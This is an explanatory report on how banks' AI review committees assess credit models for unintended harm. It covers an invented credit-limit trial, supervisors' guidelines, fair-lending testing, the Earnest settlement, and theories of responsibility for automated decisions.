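The risk rating depends on three factual questions. Could the system restrict a customer's access to money? Does it use data for a purpose customers wouldn't expect? Does it act without a person's approval? One "yes" is enough for a high rating, and all three answers are yes for this proposal. The manager can't lower the rating herself, so the proposal goes to the full committee.

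#### Questions and evidence

Before the meeting, the bank's ethics team asks for evidence.

| Question | Evidence requested | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bank need the spending data? | A second model that uses only balances and repayments | With 12,000 cuts, it finds 1,080 of the 1,200 future defaulters |
| Which purchases count against a customer? | The types of shop and service with the most weight | Gambling and cash withdrawals, but also pharmacies and counselling |
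| What would a cut do to people who keep paying? | Their card usage before and after | It would push 4,000 of them above 70% of their limit |
| What will the bank tell customers? | The draft letter | The letter mentions a "routine review" and gives no reason |
| Who can reverse a cut? | The staffing plan | Call-centre staff would take the calls but couldn't change a limit |

According to the first answer, the model that uses spending data identifies only 120 more defaulters than the simpler model, so the data is worth £180,000, not the £1.8 million on the form. The committee has to decide whether that sum justifies reading customers' purchases.

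The third answer points to a harm outside the bank. If a customer owes £1,500 on a card with a £5,000 limit, as Anna does, and the bank cuts her limit to £2,000, her usage rises from 30% to 75% even though she has borrowed nothing more. Other lenders may then lower her score. Unlike Anna's 75%, which was a mistake, this figure would be accurate and caused by the bank's own decision.

The team also asks for results by age and sex, and asks the lawyers about payments to pharmacies and counsellors, because these may reveal something about a customer's health.

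#### The meeting

The product manager presents the proposal, answers questions and leaves before the vote. A debt adviser from outside the bank wants to reject it because the simpler model does nearly as well. The head of risk replies that gambling and repeated cash withdrawals can be early signs of trouble, and that a lower limit might keep people from running up debts they can't repay, though nobody at the meeting knows whether it would.

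The seven voting members approve a trial by five votes to two, and the two who disagree put their reasons on record. The approval has six conditions:

1. The model must ignore payments for health care and counselling, and to religious organisations and trade unions. The ethics team has to check this before launch.
2. No cut may push a customer's usage above 50%.
3. The bank must give 30 days' notice and the main reason, and offer a review by an underwriter who can restore the limit within five working days.
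4. The bank may cut the limits of only 2,000 of the 12,000 customers, chosen at random. The other 10,000 keep theirs.
5. The trial pauses if underwriters restore more than 15% of the limits.
6. The approval ends after six months unless the committee renews it.

Each condition is specific enough for somebody to check whether the department has met it, unlike a promise to "monitor outcomes closely". Under the second condition, the bank can't lower the limit below £3,000 for the customer who owes £1,500. The fourth would let the bank see how similar customers behave if it leaves them alone, a comparison it lacks when it refuses a loan.

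#### The review after six months

Of the 2,000 customers, 300 asked for a review and underwriters restored 180 limits. That was 60% of the cases reviewed but only 9% of all cuts, too few to trigger a pause in the trial. Some of the 1,700 customers who didn't ask for a review presumably had equally good cases. Because the trigger depended on how many people complained, the committee now also asks underwriters to check a random sample of unchallenged cuts.

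The files show that 70 of the 180 customers had paid for one large event, such as a funeral, and then returned to their normal spending. The committee tells the department to look for the same pattern among the customers whose limits are still reduced, since changing the model wouldn't help them.

In the trial group, 4.9% of customers defaulted, compared with 5.0% of those who kept their limits. This difference could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't support the idea that the cuts protect customers from debt. The cuts did reduce the bank's average loss per default by £900, or about £88,000 over 98 defaults. The committee refuses to extend the cuts to the other 10,000 customers. It renews the trial for six months with the simpler model, which doesn't use purchase data.

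### Does a committee slow everything down?

That procedure would be excessive for a tool that drafts internal meeting minutes. Suppose a committee meets twice a month and can discuss four proposals each time, or 96 a year. If staff submit 600 proposals in a year, 504 will still be waiting at the end of it, which is more than five years' work for the committee.

Slow reviews can also make the bank less safe. Nearly all the executives in the FT Longitude survey knew of a language model outside their bank's formal governance. The survey didn't establish why, but a long queue for approval gives people an obvious reason not to seek it.

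The usual response is to route proposals by risk. In animal research, a scientist whose experiment won't cause much pain can apply for an expedited review, in which one or a few members either approve the project or send it to the full committee. The Northeastern University guide proposes something similar for AI. Of the 600 proposals, 450 might be low-risk and need only a checklist and one reviewer. The ethics team could handle another 120, leaving 30 for the committee, which would have time to discuss each one properly.

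Routing gives much of the real power to whoever assigns the rating. If 2% of the 450 low-rated proposals are actually high-risk, nine high-risk uses a year will never reach the committee. A bank that fully reviewed a random 10% of the low-rated proposals would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the nine. Factual questions like those in the invented form also help, because a manager who would call her own project "low-risk" is less likely to deny in writing that it can restrict a customer's account.

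A low rating can also go out of date. An assistant that drafts minutes becomes much riskier if a team starts using it to summarise loan files for underwriters, even if the software hasn't changed. A new purpose should therefore require a new rating. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that systems that keep learning after approval may gradually stop resembling the version the firm tested. Approvals for these systems need to limit how far their behaviour may change before they return to the committee.

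### What supervisors expect

Supervisors mostly specify who must oversee AI and leave banks to decide which committees they need.

Singapore's MAS issued its final guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that MAS expects boards and senior managers to provide effective oversight with clear accountability. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on controls throughout a system's life by October 2028. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents.

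The draft of November 2025 dealt with committees more directly. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) took it to expect a cross-functional committee at any firm with material exposure to AI risk. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* said only that dedicated cross-functional oversight "may be expected" in that situation. Under the looser reading, a monthly meeting with no power to refuse anything might be enough. Both versions tie a firm's duties to its risks, and Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists risk-proportionate application among the final guidelines' key expectations. That supports routing systems by risk, so a bank needn't send every chatbot to the same committee as its credit model.

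In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect in May 2027, after an 18-month transition, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*. The guideline applies to all models, including AI. Some firms wanted a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI explained in the letter published with the guideline that it had deliberately kept the definition broad and expected firms to manage each model according to its risk rating. OSFI also wants several kinds of expertise involved, with legal and ethical professionals where appropriate, according to Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions*. A committee is an obvious way to bring them together, but the guideline also allows a single person to approve a model.

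A notice from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor, makes boards and senior management accountable for all decisions that generative AI drives, according to Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines*. Under HKMA (2026), they also remain responsible for approving and overseeing the use of alternative data, which means information beyond the usual credit records. Banks must consider consent, fairness and privacy when they use such data. The invented model that reads customers' purchases would probably come under these principles, so a bank in Hong Kong would need a clear reporting line from its review committee to senior management. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement, said in 2026 that the HKMA would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a failure in a bank's internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks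 need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

Australia's prudential regulator has called for a "step-change" in how firms govern AI, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The country's markets regulator then told firms, in a letter on cyber security, to support their governance with evidence such as test results and independent validation, and not to rely on assurances alone. The same standard would suit an AI review committee, which could easily end up relying on project managers' assurances.

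A committee appointed by India's central bank recommended in August 2025 that financial firms adopt a board-approved AI policy. Firms would still need reviewers to apply the policy's rules to each proposal.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require an ethics committee, but Article 27 requires a bank to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system to judge their creditworthiness. The bank must describe who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for governance and complaints. Like the Act's other duties for credit scoring, this one starts in December 2027. A bank that already has a review committee could add these questions to its intake form, so that the members see the answers while they can still refuse the proposal.

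## How committees look for unintended harm, and how well they do it

An unintended consequence is an effect that played no part in the bank's reasons for using a system, and it can occur even when the system works as designed. In the invented proposal to cut credit limits, for example, the card department only wanted to reduce its losses, but the system would have pushed 4,000 reliable customers above 70% of their limits. If a committee sees that figure and approves the system anyway, the harm is still unintended, but the bank has knowingly accepted it.

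### How harm arises when nobody intends it

A model can refuse one group more often without any data on who belongs to it, because other variables act as stand-ins. Earnest, an American student-loan company, scored applicants for refinancing partly on their college's Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which that college's students default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement that ended an investigation of Earnest, that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denies the allegations. Even if the variable helped to predict defaults, an applicant with a good salary and no missed payments could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted.

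More flexible models can make unintended harm worse. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research on US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues (2022), who found that machine learning widened the differences in credit outcomes between racial groups, mainly because it picked up relationships that simpler models missed. They also cite Bartlett and colleagues (2022), who found that algorithmic lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates, though the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders. A committee therefore can't tell much from a proposal's use of machine learning alone and has to ask what the new system would replace.

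People with thin records (little or no history of borrowing) can lose out even when the bank's estimate of their risk is right on average. Suppose 1,000 such people apply and 12% of them would default. A bank that breaks even at a 10% default rate refuses them all. If 600 of them have a 5% risk and 400 have a 22.5% risk, the 600 would have been good customers, but the model couldn't pick them out. Records of rent payments might have separated the two groups, if the bank had collected any.

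Customers also change their behaviour once they learn, or guess, what a model rewards. If customers hear that payments to counsellors lower a credit limit, some will avoid counselling and others will pay for it in cash. A model that counts cash withdrawals as a warning sign will lower the scores of those who switched. This also hurts the bank, because customers who know how the model works start to look safer than equally sound customers who don't.

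Past refusals can shape new models, because a bank has few repayment records for the types of applicant it has rarely accepted. The problem is worse if modellers train a system to copy earlier decisions instead of predicting repayment, because the system then reproduces the lender's old mistakes along with its good judgements. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its decisions on refinancing, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair.

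Some harm appears only when several systems interact. Say a fraud system wrongly freezes Anna's current account for three days, so her card payment fails. The card company reports the missed payment to a credit bureau, and her score falls at every lender that uses the bureau's file. The fraud team sees one false alarm that it fixed quickly, and the credit model has processed an accurate record. A committee that reviewed the two systems separately might well approve both.

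In Aldridge and Krawciw's synthetic simulation of two agents crowding into similar trades, the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. These figures don't apply to lending, but lenders that buy their scores from the same company could all wrongly refuse the same person, who would then have nowhere else to borrow.

### Checks before launch

An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system could harm and what the bank will do about it. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require one for credit scoring, which must also state how long and how often the bank will use the system. The bank must update the assessment when the facts change and report the results to the market surveillance authority. It may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the company that built the system.

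Article 27 requires a bank to write down the groups at risk while it can still change the system. But it doesn't prescribe a fairness test or set a level of harm at which the bank must abandon its plans. A bank could fill in most of the assessment from its supplier's paperwork without testing the model on its own applicants. A committee should therefore ask for the figures behind each risk in the assessment.

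Reviewers also check the model's inputs. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe how reviewers at US lenders ask whether each variable makes sense as a sign of creditworthiness and measure how closely it tracks a protected characteristic such as race. A former regulator told the researchers that institutions often keep colour-coded lists of variables. Modellers must not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear connection with credit.

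A review like this would have had a good chance of catching the Cohort Default Rate, because reviewers who see a variable based on a person's college are likely to ask who goes there. It works less well for combinations of variables. An address, a type of phone and a shopping habit might each reveal little about a person's race, but a model that uses all three can infer much more.

### What a ratio of 0.75 shows

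Lenders can also compare results. A bank runs the model on a set of applicants and works out the approval rate in each group. Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B:

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75.

The adverse impact ratio here is 0.75, which means the model approves applicants from group B three-quarters as often as applicants from group A. American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level in hiring, and some lenders use it too, so a ratio of 0.75 would probably prompt a closer look.

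The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. With 40 applicants in each group, a gap at least this wide would occur roughly one time in five even if the true approval rates were equal. With 1,000 in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Nor does the ratio show why the gap exists. Take 1,000 applicants from each group and a bank that means to lend to everyone whose risk of default is below 10%:

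| What the model does | Applicants truly below 10% risk | Applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures risk correctly in both groups | 600 in A, 450 in B | 600 in A, 450 in B | 0.75 |
| Overstates risk for some of group B | 600 in A, 600 in B | 600 in A, 450 in B | 0.75 |

If the model measures risk correctly, the gap comes from differences in the applicants' finances. Those differences may have unjust causes, and a committee may still want to address them. If the model overstates risk in group B, the bank denies loans to 150 people who met its own standard.

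Repayment records can help tell these situations apart. Suppose the model predicts that 8% of a set of borrowers will default. If 8% of those from group A default but only 5% of those from group B do, the model is overstating group B's risk. The bank can't run this check on the 150 people it refused, and before launch it has to rely on old loans.

A ratio close to 1 can also mislead, because it covers only the people who reached the model. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically turned away applicants without at least a green card before they could submit a full application, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. A comparison of completed applications would have missed them. Two groups with equal approval rates may also pay different interest rates.

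American lenders generally don't have data on applicants' race outside mortgage lending. Black and colleagues report that many lenders estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address. Mistakes in the estimates can hide a gap. If the two groups are the same size and the method assigns 20% of each to the other, with errors unrelated to approval, the measured approval rates become 57% and 48%. With no change to the model, the ratio rises to 0.84, above the warning level.

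### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a test finds a gap, the bank can look for another model that predicts about as well but treats the groups more equally. Most of the people who described such searches to Black and colleagues relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model, check the gap, and repeat for each of the others. This can work for a short points-based scorecard. In a large machine-learning model, removing one variable often changes very little because other variables supply the same information.

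A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that lose no more than 1% or 2% in performance. The result depends heavily on that tolerance. One outside specialist described modellers whose model had a KS of 0.50, some of whom would reject any alternative with a lower KS, even 0.49. KS is the largest difference, across all possible cutoff scores, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who score below the cutoff.

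| Loss of performance the lender allows | Lowest acceptable KS | Which alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40 qualify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | None |
| 2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.475 | 0.49 and 0.48 |

The specialist pointed out that some lenders let a model get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before they retrain it, and asked why they wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The losses do add up, since a fairer model that starts at 0.49 will also age, but that is a reason to retrain it sooner, and a committee can ask the business to estimate the cost. If the business rejects an alternative over a hundredth of a point on KS, the committee should ask how much money that difference is worth.

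### Complaints and overrides after launch

Tests before launch reveal little about how customers will adapt to a system or how it will interact with others, so a committee also needs reports from daily use. Suppose 30 customers complain in one month that a frozen account made a card payment fail. Each department's figures may look normal, but a committee that receives complaints from both the fraud and credit teams could spot the connection. Repeated overrides for the same reason can also point to a problem.

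Complaints are more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating how common a fault is. Customers who don't know why they were refused can't complain about a proxy variable, so a committee will probably wait a long time for complaints about one.

Employees may notice a fault before any customer does. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, employees at Earnest expressed concern in internal chat messages that underwriters were misapplying manual adjustments to applicants' risk. Such concerns help customers only if they reach someone who can investigate and who won't punish the person raising them.

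### What makes American lenders test their models

Lenders have checked models for discrimination for much longer than they have had AI review committees. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from 1974, and Black and colleagues consider the resulting fair-lending programmes likely the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Like an AI review committee, a fair-lending team looks for harm in a model that colleagues want to use.

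American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without a good enough business reason. The interviews show that lenders share some basic checks for both but differ greatly in how far they go:

| Part of the work | What lenders have in common | What varies |
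|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Everyone interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated team | How much influence the team has |
| Inputs | Reviews for protected characteristics and obvious stand-ins | How closely a variable may track race before it causes concern |
| Results | The deepest testing for models that pose the most risk to customers | Which measures count, what gap triggers action, and whether ordinary models need a test |
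| Alternatives | Some search when a test finds a disparity | The method, and how much performance the lender will give up |
| Groups | Tests by race and sex | Whether anyone tests for other characteristics the law protects |

One lawyer's bank often ran no statistical tests on conventional credit models because it wasn't sure what it would change in response to the results. Another institution considered a model low-risk if its predictions for each group matched that group's past default rates. This comparison can reveal a model that exaggerates differences between groups. But past default rates are an imperfect standard because they come only from people the lender accepted, on the terms it gave them.

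#### Examiners mattered more than lawsuits

US financial regulators can send examiners to inspect a lender's models without waiting for a complaint. Interviewees described these examinations as the main reason for their work, much more important than the risk of lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". A specialist who knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there and thought insurers wouldn't start until somebody required it.

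One engineer said firms had little interest in testing for characteristics other than race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied. Regulators also didn't specify exactly which measures to use or what gaps were acceptable. Some lenders used that freedom to try better methods, while others did the minimum.

#### The business makes the final decision

The fair-lending team usually only advises, and an executive can reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. The business side also decides, nearly always case by case, how much performance to give up for such a model. One lawyer didn't think the law required lenders to make unprofitable decisions. A less discriminatory model is therefore most likely to be adopted when it costs the lender almost nothing.

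Even a willing modeller may be unable to fix a problem. Many lenders keep demographic data, and sometimes the test results, away from the people who build models, so that nobody can put race into a model. One engineer said that after a bad result, modellers were told only to change the model, so they didn't know what to change. Another left a job partly because of this separation.

One institution compromises by letting its modellers use an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. It limits how often they may run the tool, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could work out much of the hidden information from the results.

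Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and people who work in compliance have reasons to describe it favourably. The interviews are good evidence that examinations lead lenders to run tests, but they cover practices rather than results, so they can't show how many applicants got a loan because of those tests.

### The change to Regulation B

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed the federal rule behind much of this testing by removing the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking variable as a stand-in for race. But if a lender's use of a college's default rate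 unintentionally puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, the bureau no longer regards that use as a violation of the Act.

The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but, unlike some civil rights laws, has no wording about effects. It also fears that liability for effects might lead lenders to consider race when they design policies, or discourage them from using new methods. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many opponents cited congressional reports from the 1970s that favoured examining effects, and argued that examining them matters more as lenders adopt AI.

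The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does, but the CFPB says no court has specifically ruled on the question.

The courts may now settle it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from a group representing them. A Law360 headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, indicates that theirs is the second such lawsuit.

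The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rules, which mortgage bankers are suing to stop (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

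A lender that operates across the country therefore still has legal reasons to test its models, but federal examiners have less reason to ask about the results. If examiners were the main motive for testing, some lenders will probably test less. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty can increase a firm's legal risk. A review committee can still require the tests under bank policy, but it will have to persuade the business that they are worth doing.

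### What regulators have found and required

*Beware the gap* (2024), a report by Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, examined how financial firms govern AI. It reviewed 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, which had 624 uses of AI that affected consumers as of December 2023, according to Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC report on AI governance* (2024). Nearly half of the firms had no AI policy that considered fairness, inclusivity or accessibility, as The Adviser's *ASIC warns of potential AI 'governance gap'* reports. A review committee at a firm without such a policy would have lacked an internal standard of fairness to apply.

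These figures are almost three years old and describe firms' policies, which may differ from what staff do. ASIC wanted firms to have adequate governance before they deployed AI. It began following up with several of the 23 firms in March 2025, according to an update to *ASIC Report Warns of AI Governance Gaps in Australia's Financial Services Sector* (Werner, 2024), though that account comes from an AI company's website.

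The settlement with Earnest shows in more detail what a regulator wants from internal oversight. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest's policy already required the compliance officer to receive a written certificate that each new lending criterion complied with the fair-lending policy, but the Office alleged that the officer never received one.

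Under the settlement, Earnest has to:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team with a chairperson responsible for its work and for fairness testing;
- let anyone at the company report concerns about bias to the team without repercussions, and have a process for responding;
- test its underwriting models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of models with their data, dates of use and test results;
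- make sure that staff who override scores or prices don't break discrimination law;
- report to the Attorney General on its compliance, with annual reports for three years after the first.

These terms make it harder for the company to adopt a check and never carry it out, because a named person has to run the tests and an outside authority can ask for the results. But they don't expressly give the oversight team power to block a model, and they don't require outside members. The settlement also bans the company from using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank as inputs. The ban is crude, since it applies even where a variable might do no harm, but a manager can't overrule it to improve next quarter's figures.

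### Are committees for show?

Critics of corporate ethics bodies suspect that companies set them up mainly to look responsible. Applied to a bank, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The committee can't stop a launch.
2. It sees a system only after the business has built it.
3. It works in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the bank follows its advice.
4. It depends on the business for money, evidence and its members' careers.
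5. Therefore it improves the bank's image without changing its decisions.

The fair-lending interviews give some support to each premise. Executives could overrule the team, testing often came after modellers had finished, and the business influenced what counted as an acceptable alternative. Supervision of fair lending is confidential, so the public sees little of it. Banks' own accounts don't provide the missing information, since the NatWest interview about its ethics panel included no example of a system the panel had changed.

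One engineer also told Black and colleagues that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of searching for alternatives, mainly to satisfy the regulator. When a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparity, it often writes a memo justifying the decision, and this can take the place of fixing the model.

Advice can change a decision even without a veto. In the same interviews, one engineer's firm searched many alternative models until it could show it had done as well as its budget allowed. Another firm adopted a newer method of reducing bias, which the engineer found far more effective than dropping variables. Regulators had not prescribed either approach.

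Even a memo written for show can be useful. According to one interviewee, it records whether the lender found a fairer model and, if so, why the lender didn't use it. An executive who rejects a fairer model therefore leaves a written reason that an examiner can question later. The memo is much less useful if no examiner ever asks for it.

Defenders of internal oversight can also point out that regulated lenders have teams and tests that other companies don't reliably have. Critics can accept this but credit the examiners, as many of the interviewees did. The two sides disagree about whether an internal body changes anything when nobody outside the bank is checking. The new Regulation B may provide some evidence. If lenders with strong internal teams keep testing while others stop, the teams probably have some influence of their own, although state laws and the pending lawsuits will complicate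 the comparison.

None of this evidence links having a committee to better outcomes for customers. Black and colleagues studied what lenders do, and ASIC reviewed how firms govern AI. A simple comparison of banks with and without committees wouldn't show whether committees help, because a bank that sets one up voluntarily is probably more careful in other ways. A large bank could learn more by introducing committee review in randomly chosen departments a year before the others, then comparing their wrongful refusals and approval gaps.

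A bank could also test its committee on old cases. It might give members the original papers for 20 unfamiliar systems, 10 of which later harmed customers, without telling them which. If the committee objected to eight of the harmful systems and seven of the harmless ones, it would have shown little ability to tell them apart. If it objected to eight harmful systems and only one harmless one, the bank would have good evidence that its members can recognise harmful systems in advance, though not that managers would listen to them.

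## Who answers for an automated decision

Suppose a bank buys its credit model from a software vendor. In March the vendor sends an update that changes how the model fills in a missing credit limit. Over the next six months 150,000 people apply for loans, and the change causes the model to wrongly refuse 1,500 of them, including Anna. A reviewer confirms the refusals, handling 400 a day. The bank's AI review committee approved the model a year earlier, after reading the vendor's test results. The head of consumer lending, a senior manager, owns the loan product and reads a monthly report on it.

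If Anna asked who was responsible, each of them could point to someone else. The vendor only supplies a score, and the bank decides what to do with it. The reviewer trusted a model that the committee had approved. The committee approved an earlier version, and the head of lending never saw Anna's file. All of this is true, but "responsible" can mean at least four things, and some of these excuses are valid only for some of those meanings.

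### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

A person or company causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without what they did. By that test, the vendor, the reviewer, the committee, the head of lending and the card company that never reported Anna's credit limit all helped to cause her refusal.

Blaming people is normally fair only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that it could do harm.

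Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make a person or company pay compensation, put something right or accept a penalty. Sometimes a company is liable even if no individual was careless. Under the GDPR, a company whose breach of the rules harms someone owes compensation unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A bank that broke those rules might therefore owe Anna money even if none of its staff deserved blame.

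*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

This definition excludes much of what companies call accountability. When a bank explains a refusal to Anna, the only consequence she can impose is taking her business elsewhere. An ombudsman who can question the bank and order it to pay her £200 is a forum in the full sense. The consequences only have to be possible, so a manager who gives good answers and keeps her bonus has still been accountable.

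Accountability can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A head of lending who starts in September has to explain what has gone wrong since March, even though she didn't cause it.

The committee is a harder case because it can be both a forum and an actor. It is a forum when a product manager presents a proposal, and an actor when the board asks why it approved the proposal. If nobody asks, the committee can approve systems without having to answer for its decisions.

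### What each of them controlled and knew

| | Controlled | Knew | Could have found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The update, its tests and any notice to the bank | That the rule for missing limits had changed | How often its customers' data lacks limits |
| Reviewer | Whether to confirm each refusal | Each applicant's score and the recommended outcome | That a limit was missing, with time to open the file |
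| Committee | The approval and its conditions | Test results for the earlier version | That the vendor could change the model without asking |
| Head of lending | Staffing, the contract and whether to pause the model | That refusals had risen from 33% to 34% | The cause, by having staff check some files |

The vendor has the weakest excuse because it chose the new rule and could have tested it on files with missing limits. If it also failed to tell the bank about the change, it took away the bank's chance to run its own test.

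It is less clear whether the head of lending deserves blame. With 25,000 applications a month, chance alone would typically move the refusal rate by about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise of a full point was worth asking about. It could have had an innocent cause, such as an advertising campaign that attracted weaker applicants. But checking a random sample of 100 refusals would have taken only 20 hours, at 12 minutes a file. About 3% of the refusals contained the fault, so the sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one faulty refusal.

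The committee made a smaller mistake by approving a model without requiring a new review when the vendor changed it. The reviewer had 72 seconds per file and nobody had told her about the update, so she deserves little blame, if any.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. His argument has these steps:

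1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on rules it has formed from data, and it may keep changing them while in use.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can always predict or control what it will do.
4. Therefore some of the harm it does has nobody who meets the condition in step 1.

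Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't bridge.

The invented bank doesn't have this gap, because the vendor's engineers wrote the rule for missing limits and could have predicted its effect. In many failures of bank models, the mistake is probably in data handling, staffing or a contract, which people control even if the model itself learned from data.

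A better example for Matthias would be a model that keeps learning and starts to refuse people who have recently changed their phone number. Nobody wrote that rule or expected it. Step 3 is then true, and the dispute is over what "well enough" means in step 1. The bank couldn't predict this particular error, but it knew the model would make some unexpected ones and chose how closely to watch it, so it is responsible for that choice.

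Organisations can also decide in advance who will answer for a model's decisions. Before the launch, the head of lending agrees in writing to explain the model's mistakes, have them corrected and see that customers get redress. When the phone-number error appears, the bank doesn't have to look for somebody who foresaw it.

This reply addresses accountability but not blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci similarly treat gaps in culpability and gaps in accountability as different problems in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If the head of lending watched the model properly and still couldn't have foreseen the error, she must answer for it, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. That seems acceptable for a wrongly refused loan, because Anna needs an explanation, a fresh decision and perhaps £200, none of which requires finding someone to blame. It would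 be much less acceptable if the bank had deliberately bought a model that nobody could monitor, but then people could be blamed for buying it.

### The moral crumple zone

Deciding in advance who will answer for an automated decision works badly if that person has no power over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, people paid more attention to the operators' mistakes than to how the machinery had confused them.

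The aftermath of Elaine Herzberg's death partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which was testing the self-driving car, but they did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators weakly and for doing too little about the inattention that such a job makes likely.

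The reviewer is the person in the bank most likely to be blamed for failures she had little control over. Her name is on all 51,000 refusals from those six months, so a manager who opens the log will find her first. The decision to give her 400 files a day may be recorded only as a line in a staffing budget.

Safety investigators use the substitution test to check whether a similar person in the same position would have done the same. Suppose the bank mixes 20 of the faulty files with ordinary ones and gives them to ten other reviewers, with 72 seconds per file. If they catch an average of two faulty files and the original reviewer caught one, the bank has no good reason to single her out. If their average rises to 14 when they have 12 minutes per file, most of the missed errors come from the workload, and whoever set it should explain it.

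A senior manager can end up in the same position. If the bank names the head of lending as the model's owner but lets the technology department control the contract and the budget, she will take the blame for a system she can't change.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many people contribute to an organisation's decision, it is hard even in principle to say who was responsible for the result. Unlike a responsibility gap, this problem can arise without a machine.

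A committee can make it harder to tell who is accountable. If seven members approve a model by five votes to two, each of the five can truthfully say that the bank would have launched it without their vote. The head of lending may also feel that the approval has relieved her of responsibility.

Extra layers of checking can make people less careful too. Suppose four people check a system separately, and each has a 50% chance of catching a fault when working as if nobody else will look. All four miss it about 6% of the time. If each relaxes because of the other three, and their chance of catching it falls to 20%, all four miss it 41% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% miss rate of one careful checker.

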